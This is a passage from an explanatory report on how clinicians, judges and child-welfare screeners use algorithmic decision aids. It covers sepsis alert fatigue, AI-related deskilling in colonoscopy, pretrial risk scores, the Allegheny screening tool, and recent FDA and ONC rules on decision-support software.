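By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Hospitals had again widely adopted a version before an independent test at several sites, but this time the results broadly supported the company's figures.

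### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving many that turned out to be false or unimportant. At Michigan's 60% setting, the second version would flag about 188 of every 1,000 patients, of whom about 25 would have sepsis. A nurse who checks flagged patients would find an average of six or seven without sepsis for each one with it, and would learn, correctly, that most alerts are false.

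People seem to adjust how often they respond to alarms according to how often the alarms are true. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants responded at about the same rate as the alarms were true. If nurses did the same with alerts that were right 13% of the time, and could not tell the true ones apart, they would act on 13% of true alerts. An alert that catches 60% of cases would then lead to action in only about 8% of cases. Nurses would probably do better, because they have other information about their patients and much more at stake than participants in an experiment. Still, the calculation shows how a fairly sensitive model can have little effect.

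A hospital can help fewer patients by making a sepsis model more sensitive. Suppose the model catches 60% of cases and staff respond to half of the alerts, so that 30% of patients with sepsis benefit. If the hospital lowers the alert threshold to catch 80% of cases, and the extra false alarms reduce the response rate to 30%, only 24% benefit.

A nurse who has just examined the patient may dismiss an alert for a good reason, not because of fatigue. But if dismissing alerts becomes automatic, she will close them without looking at the patient and may miss a true one. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using only a log of dismissed alerts. They would also need to know what she looked at before closing each alert, and how often patients became ill after their alerts were dismissed.

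Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule under which a patient who triggers an alert cannot trigger another for eight hours. The rule greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. It is also risky because a patient who gets worse two hours after a false alarm will not trigger a new alert. The researchers suggest having a bedside nurse or a team meeting sort the true alerts from the false ones. That may work well if the hospital counts the staff time as part of the cost of the system.

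Fewer alerts would not prevent errors of omission either. At Michigan, an unflagged patient still has about a 2% chance of developing sepsis, compared with 4% for the average patient.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

Unlike alert fatigue, which affects how staff use a system, deskilling affects what they can do without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American doctors and 70% of American nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Direct evidence of deskilling is scarce, and Sánchez found only one study of it in clinical practice, from Poland.

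In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and removes growths called polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates have a lower risk of bowel cancer later. AI systems draw a box around suspected polyps on the screen. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, these systems raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

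Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system.

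| Period and type of examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

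The last row of the table is a reason to doubt the deskilling explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas in fewer patients than they had unaided a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. Deskilling might explain it if doctors had become less attentive even with the system on, but a simpler explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists. The centres performed 1,382 of the relevant examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Patients from a waiting list may have had a lower risk, and busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the reason for the examination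 was unknown in 37% of cases, so adjusting for age and sex could not remove any unrecorded differences.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the second group should have had a higher detection rate, because it included more men and more patients under sedation. The argument about men is reasonable, but sedation had no clear association with detection in their data, and the second group was slightly younger, which would lower the rate.

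The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among 14 male doctors. If each group had kept its earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period, with the five women accounting for roughly 26 of them. There is no obvious reason why AI should deskill women more than men. Something may have changed at the centres where these five worked, or their earlier rates may have been unusually high by chance. The researchers mention the second possibility for centres that started with high rates.

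Even if the fall was real, doctors may not have lost the ability to recognise adenomas. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said in an interview that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without AI or carried out the examination differently, according to *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. A doctor who has become less thorough might recover within a week of being told, but one who can no longer spot flat, pale growths might need retraining.

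### Colonoscopy in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp and judged it to be at least 5 mm across.

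| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last phases after adjustment. Three of the six experienced doctors did better in the last phase and three did worse.

This result does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen by about five percentage points, nearly as much as in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, and their last-phase examinations took place on average about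 17 months after those in the first phase, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

The timing of the measurements may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore be temporary. A temporary effect would fit a change in habits better than a lasting loss of skill.

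Evidence from Japan counts against this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues studied one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, the hospital used AI for some patients and not others during the same period, but Pedersen and colleagues report that unaided detection did not decline. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, so this study could also have missed a loss.

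Polyp size may also explain the difference in results. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 mm. If doctors who are used to AI stop searching carefully for tiny polyps, the Norwegian study would not have shown it. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, stayed at 0.06 per examination. In both studies, then, doctors may not have become much worse at finding the growths most likely to turn into cancer, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be confident of this.

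Doctors who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill to work without it. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better on their own. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily account for the result.

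A better test would assign doctors, rather than patients, to several months with or without AI. All the doctors would then work without AI, on similar patients, for long enough to show whether any loss persisted. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI. Researchers should record inspection times and have independent experts review the videos, to learn whether doctors overlooked visible polyps or never brought them into view. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would take about 820 examinations in each group, and more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. Detecting a fall half that size would take about four times as many.

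If doctors in earlier trials of AI alternated between AI-assisted and unaided examinations, and their unaided work suffered as a result, those trials would have overstated the benefit of AI. In the second Polish period, AI appears to add three points compared with unaided examinations, but nothing compared with the doctors' own earlier work. The change in patients makes the comparison with earlier work unreliable, but researchers could check whether doctors in the comparison groups of other trials had been using AI at the time.

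### Incentives, drift and confounding

A trial could have measured CAD's accuracy, but it would not have shown how widely clinics would adopt it when insurers paid for each use. Trial organisers decide who gets the system and often remove the pressures that shape its use elsewhere.

Long observation can also reveal *drift*, a change in a system's performance as its surroundings change. If a hospital starts ordering blood tests earlier, a sepsis model receives different information even though the model is the same. The hospital's patients may also change, as they did in Poland. A trial that ended before such a change cannot detect its effect, which is one reason to keep measuring performance after deployment.

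Large samples make the estimates in these studies more precise but do not remove confounding, meaning differences between the groups that also affect the result. In Lehman's study, 73% of women in the CAD group had had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 58% in the group without CAD. Slow-growing cancers accumulate between screenings and are often easier to find, so a group with longer intervals between mammograms should have higher sensitivity. Suppose radiologists find 95% of slow-growing cancers and 75% of fast-growing ones, with or without CAD. If slow-growing cancers make up half of the cases in one group and 60% in the other, sensitivity will be 85% in the first and 87% in the second. Lehman and colleagues found the same difference. They adjusted for the time since the last mammogram, but an unrecorded difference of similar size between the groups could produce the entire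 result.

Hospitals could make such comparisons much more reliable at little cost. A group that plans to introduce a system at ten sites over a year has to choose an order anyway, so it could do so by lot. Sites still waiting would then be a fair comparison for those that had started, even during events such as Poland's suspension of screening, which would affect both. The group could also switch the system off for randomly chosen weeks and measure how well staff manage without it, if it judged this safe for patients.

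## Risk scores in courts and child protection

A court that jails a defendant until trial never learns whether he would have committed a crime if released, whereas a breast screening service eventually learns about most of the cancers its readers missed. Even people who agree about the risk may disagree about the decision, because a judge must weigh a defendant's liberty against public safety, and a child protection worker must weigh possible danger to a child against the harm of a needless investigation.

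In courts, as in the Kenyan clinics, users often set the system's advice aside. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the research on judges and concluded that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### What a judge sees

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that some American courts use at a defendant's first hearing after arrest. A formula uses nine factors drawn from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, and leaves out race and sex. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policy, state law and available resources to recommend how to treat the defendant, but the judge does not have to follow the recommendation. In Dane County,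 Wisconsin, the main choice is between a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant without payment, and *cash bail*, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail.

The scores are predictions, but the recommendation also depends on a value judgment about how many people a county is willing to hold on money bail to prevent one crime or missed court date. Two counties could therefore give the same defendant identical scores and opposite recommendations. Albright studied Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations changed but the predictions shown to judges stayed the same, and found that the recommendations themselves affected bail decisions. Adding a recommendation to a score can thus change what judges do without giving them any new information about the defendant.

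### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in 2011. A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

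One possible reason is that judges receive lopsided feedback. Suppose 10 of every 100 low-risk defendants would commit a crime if released. A judge who releases all 100 may hear about the 10. If she jails them all, nobody can identify the 90 she jailed unnecessarily. Experience could therefore make her less willing to follow recommendations to release, even if the score is accurate. Stevenson's figures do not test this explanation, but it would fit the fear of blame that doctors described in the trauma study.

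Another Kentucky programme bypassed judges and automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without requiring bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that it cut the total time arrestees spent in jail by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The programme covered only minor cases, so the comparison with risk scores is loose, but it suggests that judges' discretion was one reason the scores achieved so little.

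In Virginia, judges saw risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed sentences but produced no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. The state had explicitly told judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021). An earlier version of the paper reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, with no robust evidence of a fall in reoffending. It also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

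Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges had other objectives. For example, young people reoffend more often, so a formula may score a 19-year-old as high risk, while a judge may consider him less to blame than an older man. If she gives him a short sentence, she has not necessarily misjudged his risk. Under-reliance is hard to identify in sentencing because even an accurate risk score does not determine what punishment a crime deserves.

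### The Dane County experiment

Dane County tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioners, the judicial officers who run first hearings there, received the scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. The lawyers on both sides received them too, so any effect includes the influence of arguments the lawyers based on them.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Its counts give the following rates of cash bail.

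| | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner did not see the PSA | 89 of 599 (15%) | 149 of 344 (43%) | 25% |
| Commissioner saw the PSA | 70 of 613 (11%) | 173 of 335 (52%) | 26% |

Showing commissioners the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation changed which defendants had to pay bail but hardly changed how many did. Their decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of cases when they saw it and in 70% when they did not, so showing it raised agreement by about six percentage points. A court that looked only at the 76% would greatly overestimate how much its judges relied on the system.

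The change in who paid did not make the decisions detectably better. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well commissioners separated defendants who would commit a new crime on release from those who would not. A 2024 preprint of their paper gives the same result for missed court dates and violent crime. They used interim data and present the analysis as an illustration of their method, but the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), has similar results. It reports new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

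Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, or bail may have done little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If showing the PSA changed one decision in 10, and 5% of defendants respond to bail, it would change behaviour in about one case in 200, which is too few for any realistic trial to detect. Even a more accurate score would have little effect if so few defendants respond to bail.

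From January 2020, the county provided the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody without waiting for these results, and the final report came four years later. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced the change in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### Outcomes hidden by the decision

Evaluating a judge or a risk score requires knowing what each defendant would do if released. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 140 of them, or 20%. Her records don't show how many of the other 300 would have offended. If 20% would have, she chose whom to detain no better than chance, but if 80% would have, she is an excellent judge of risk. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the judge's decision determines which cases receive a label of "reoffended" or "did not".

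Studying defendants who pay cash bail and go free does not solve the problem, because the money at stake may have changed their behaviour. Randomisation solves part of the problem. The example below uses invented figures and randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each group.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 180 | 165 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 570 | 585 |
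| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Let N be the number of the 1,000 who would have stayed out of trouble if all had received signature bonds. N is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because they were assigned at random. The judge imposed cash bail unnecessarily on N − 570 people without the score and N − 585 with it, so the score prevented 15 unnecessary bails whatever N is. It also prevented 15 releases that ended in a crime. The trial shows that the score prevented 30 errors in all, but not how many remain.

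Comparing the commissioners with the PSA alone is harder because commissioners made every decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still set limits on the difference. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements affect the comparison. Among the cases where commissioners did not see the PSA, it recommended cash bail in 195 where the commissioner chose a signature bond, so the outcome under a signature bond is known. In another 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner chose cash bail, so that outcome is unknown.

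If 50 of the 195 committed a new crime, the commissioner was right about 145 and the PSA about 50. Even if the PSA was right about all 89 hidden cases, it would have 139 correct decisions, compared with the commissioner's 145. It would also have recommended cash bail unnecessarily for 145 people, compared with at most 89 for the commissioner.

The real data led to a similar conclusion. The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners did, and it was not clearly preferable under any weighting of the two kinds of error. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also harsher than the commissioners. The PSA was harsh partly because of the local formula for recommendations, which a county could relax without changing the scores.

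The hidden outcomes also weaken the evidence that the PSA predicted poorly. Griffin and colleagues found that people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores, but their study could include only defendants who spent at least a day out of jail. If commissioners never released the high scorers most likely to miss court, the score would look less predictive than it was.

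### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child neglect. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20 based on county records such as earlier reports to child welfare, contact with the criminal courts and use of behavioural health services. Its developers trained the first version on nearly 77,000 reports and 800 items of data, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, such as sexual abuse, so the score can affect the decision only for other reports.

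The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use and the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm" within two years. The review defines the predicted outcome more exactly, as a judge ordering the child's removal from home. A neglected child whom nobody investigates is unlikely to be removed, and two families in the same circumstances may have different outcomes if officials watch one more closely. The score therefore partly predicts what the authorities will do. Here too, the decisions that the system supports help determine the outcomes used to judge it.

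Screeners originally saw a numerical score and needed a supervisor's approval to drop a report with a removal score of 18 or more. Now, for many reports at either end of the scale, they see only a "high-risk" or "low-risk" label, and the software preselects the matching decision. Supervisors can override that decision and regularly do. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

### Scores that were wrong

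After the launch, the county discovered that queries to the live database had wrongly returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, so screeners had seen incorrect scores. Most were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions.

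Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the scores they had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others, which suggests that the extra investigations found real problems. Screeners corrected overstated risk less well. They investigated 57% of the reports that wrongly carried the "mandatory" label, not much below the 66% for all reports with that label. Below the top of the scale, overstated scores made no clear difference.

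The screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing any errors. Families whose scores were too low had more troubling histories, so a screener who ignored the score and read the records would have investigated them more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that when the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, screeners investigated about the same share of reports whatever score they saw.

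Screeners responded to the tool's launch by investigating a larger share of high-risk reports. That share rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. If the displayed label had caused the whole increase, the rate should not have risen for reports that wrongly showed low scores. Perhaps the tool also prompted screeners to read the records more carefully. However, large scoring errors were uncommon, so the comparison with these reports is imprecise.

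### Why these users did better than the physicians

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result, which they could not test separately. Screeners had heard or read the allegation, and they could open the records, which still held the correct history. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they could overrule it. The tool also gave no explanation that might have discouraged them from checking the records.

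The doctors in the Pakistani trial also had other information and the freedom to disagree, yet ChatGPT's errors misled them, so these cannot be the whole explanation. A legal right to overrule a system protects people only if users can tell when to use it. The kind of error probably mattered more. A screener who sees three earlier reports of neglect beside a score of 4 has a plain reason to doubt the score, even without knowing how the software works. ChatGPT's mistaken recommendations came with clinical arguments, which a doctor could refute only by reasoning through the case herself. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the doctors could check the classification only against their patients' outcomes, and they failed to learn from those.

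Researchers graded the doctors against known diagnoses, but compared the screeners with a corrected score that was only an estimate and usually close to the incorrect score. The screeners' success is encouraging, but it does not show that they would catch an error built into the model, which would also affect the corrected score.

Their advantage may not last, because screeners hired since 2016 have never done the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether these newer screeners would do as well. A label without a number also gives a screener less to compare with her own impression.

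In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, which the county's review summarises, screeners distrusted the tool but used it anyway, so trust doesn't explain the result. They did not know what data went into the score, and some tried to work it out by running the tool again with slightly different entries. Some felt pressure to follow the tool.

### Selective adherence and fairness

Letting users overrule a score can also make decisions less fair. In a 2022 article on public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc distinguish automation bias from *selective adherence*, in which users follow advice when it matches their existing beliefs, for example about an ethnic group.

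Suppose that a judge sets bail for 50% of white defendants and 55% of Black defendants with a moderate risk score. The court then introduces a recommendation to release everyone with that score without bail. The judge follows it for 40% of the white defendants and 20% of the Black defendants for whom she would have set bail. Bail falls to 30% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them grows from 5 percentage points to 14. An audit of the software would find nothing wrong because the score treats everyone alike.

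Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Albright, which found that the racial gap in incarceration widened after courts began using risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Criminal Legal News, Stevenson explains that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one.

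Selective adherence can also favour leniency. In a Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, human errors had made some recommended sentences too long or too short. Judges were more likely to follow mistakenly short recommendations for violent offences, and tended to discount recommendations that were too long.

Not all studies found this pattern. The first analysis of the Dane County data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found no substantial effect of the PSA on racial differences, but some evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no evidence that screeners widened the racial gap by following the mandatory label less often for one race than the other.

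Later studies suggest that the Allegheny tool narrowed racial gaps. In the county's review, Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) estimate that, among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, which found that a similar tool halved the racial gap in investigations.

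Before-and-after comparisons in Allegheny are less reliable, because other policies changed and the pandemic began. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises an evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers. After the tool was introduced, the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20%. It also fell by 18% for the serious allegations that the county must always investigate, for which screeners don't use the score. This suggests that the tool did not cause the whole 20% fall. The evaluators estimated that the racial gap in removals had disappeared, but this result was not statistically significant.

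The American Civil Liberties Union reached a less favourable conclusion in 2023. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, its analysis found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents.

Both findings could be true. Suppose screeners investigate 70% of high-scoring and 30% of low-scoring families, whatever their race, and 30% of Black families but only 15% of white ones have high scores. Families with the same score then receive equal treatment, yet screeners investigate 42% of Black families and 36% of white ones. Whether that gap is unfair depends on whether the higher scores reflect greater danger to children or only more contact with the public services that keep the records, and comparing families with the same score cannot settle that.

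## What regulators require

No federal agency had to approve the Allegheny tool before screeners used it. The FDA, however, regulates any medical software that counts as a medical device. Whether a decision-support system counts depends partly on whether its users can check the basis for its recommendations.

### The American exemption

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some medical software out of the FDA's jurisdiction. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) explains that the agency had arguably never had authority over some of it, and that Congress wanted to end the confusion. Decision-support software is exempt if it meets all four of the criteria that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

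1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

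The first criterion rules out exemption for mammography CAD and programs that classify photographs of moles. It also separates single measurements from continuous ones. A blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Under the third criterion, a program that advises patients cannot be exempt, even if it would be exempt when advising doctors.

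The fourth criterion deals with reliance. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built it, what data they used and how well it performed in tests. The agency also recommends that the software alert the user to missing or unexpected patient data.

In one of the agency's examples, a program reads a patient's record after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. The decision is not urgent, and the developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. But the developer does not adequately disclose which information the program uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The doctor therefore cannot review the basis for the advice, so the agency considers the program a device.

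This criterion concerns what the developer intends users to be able to do, so a developer could satisfy it with documents that no doctor reads. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but does not ask them to measure how often users follow wrong recommendations. The experiments on explanations showed that users can see the basis for a bad recommendation and still accept it.

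### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance without seeking public comment, according to Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health*, and it issued a corrected version on 29 January. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed the September 2022 version as *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), despite the year in the title, and the current version as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Neither version is legally binding.

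| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single, specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third criterion | Some scores qualify for the same non-enforcement policy |
| Support for time-critical decisions | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |
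| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion | Discussed under the fourth criterion |
| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, sufficient for the user to understand the basis of the advice |

The change on single recommendations matters most in practice. The FDA now gives examples of software for which it does not intend to enforce device requirements, including a program that recommends one antibiotic and another that estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant. These programs are still legally devices, and the agency could change its enforcement policy without a new act of Congress.

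An article in the National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is a serious gap for diagnostic software. In one example, a program may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If a program names heartburn and wrongly dismisses a heart attack, its developer may still believe that a heart attack was highly improbable. Somebody has to check the program's judgment of the alternatives on cases with known diagnoses, but the exemption does not require the FDA to do so before the software goes on sale.

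The change on urgent decisions has a limited effect. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so a program that supports urgent decisions is still a device if it fails only the fourth. Such a program also cannot benefit from the new policy on single recommendations, which applies only to software that meets the other criteria. The 6 January version kept some of the old wording under the third criterion, and the 29 January correction removed it.

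Law firms disagree about how the FDA changed its discussion of automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says the agency moved its reference to automation bias to the fourth criterion. The FDA's two texts show that Cooley is right. Both define the term, mention errors of commission and omission, and warn that urgency makes the bias worse.

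When it moved the passage, the FDA dropped one argument, that users may be more likely to accept a single answer than one from a list of options. In 2022 this had been its main reason for treating single recommendations more strictly. The evidence for that claim is mixed at best. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more often when they saw a list. The agency may have been right to drop the argument, but it still treats lists more leniently than single answers.

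### A sepsis alert and a diagnostic language model

The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's record and raises an alarm about sepsis. In 2022 the agency held that such an alert failed the third criterion, and it now holds that the alert fails the third or the fourth. A nurse who must act within minutes has no time to study how the developer tested the model.

Removing the alarm and showing only a score would probably not exempt a sepsis model from FDA device regulation. The FDA does not plan to regulate some software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, unless the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis score covers a similarly short period. On this reading, Epic's model is a device, although the guidance is non-binding and cannot settle the status of a particular product.

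A language model that suggests diagnoses is harder to classify. The FDA's examples of non-device software include a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to produce a list of possible diagnoses for a doctor to review. A language model could qualify too if it accepts only such information and the decision is not urgent. If the doctor could also upload a photograph of a rash for analysis, the image function would be a device.

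The fourth criterion is the main obstacle. A model could quote a guideline and show how each part applies to the patient, which would give the doctor something to check. But the model's explanation, however fluent, may not describe how it reached its answer. ChatGPT's errors misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even though they could consult other sources. The guidance does not specify how the developer of a general-purpose model, trained on a vast range of text, could describe its data well enough for a doctor to judge whether it suits her patients.

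American law defines a medical device by its intended purpose, so a chatbot that its developer offers for general use may fall outside the definition even when a doctor asks it about a patient. The law can therefore treat two products differently even if they give the same advice.

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which changes no rules, the FDA also asks how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea of rating them by autonomy and potential harm. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments.

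### Disclosure in hospital record systems

A second American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), required developers to disclose facts about predictive tools whether or not the FDA regulated them. ONC sets the standards for certified health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but according to the National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products.

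The HTI-1 rule required developers to give users what ONC calls a "model card" for predictive tools that came with certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The card described how the developer had designed and tested the tool. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* gives the compliance deadline as 31 December 2024.

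These duties lasted about two years. ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes both the disclosure and the risk-management requirements for predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC had proposed to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria and abolished only 14, but it still ended these duties as proposed.

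Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC gave two reasons for proposing to drop the model card requirements: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason has some merit if the cards were meant for doctors at the bedside, since a tool's average accuracy does not show which of its answers are wrong. The cards were more useful to hospitals deciding whether to buy a tool. For example, a buyer who knew that the first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor could have asked whether doctors would learn anything new from its alerts. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements.

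Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their remaining obligations under those contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. A large hospital group may be able to insist on disclosure, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

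### The European Union

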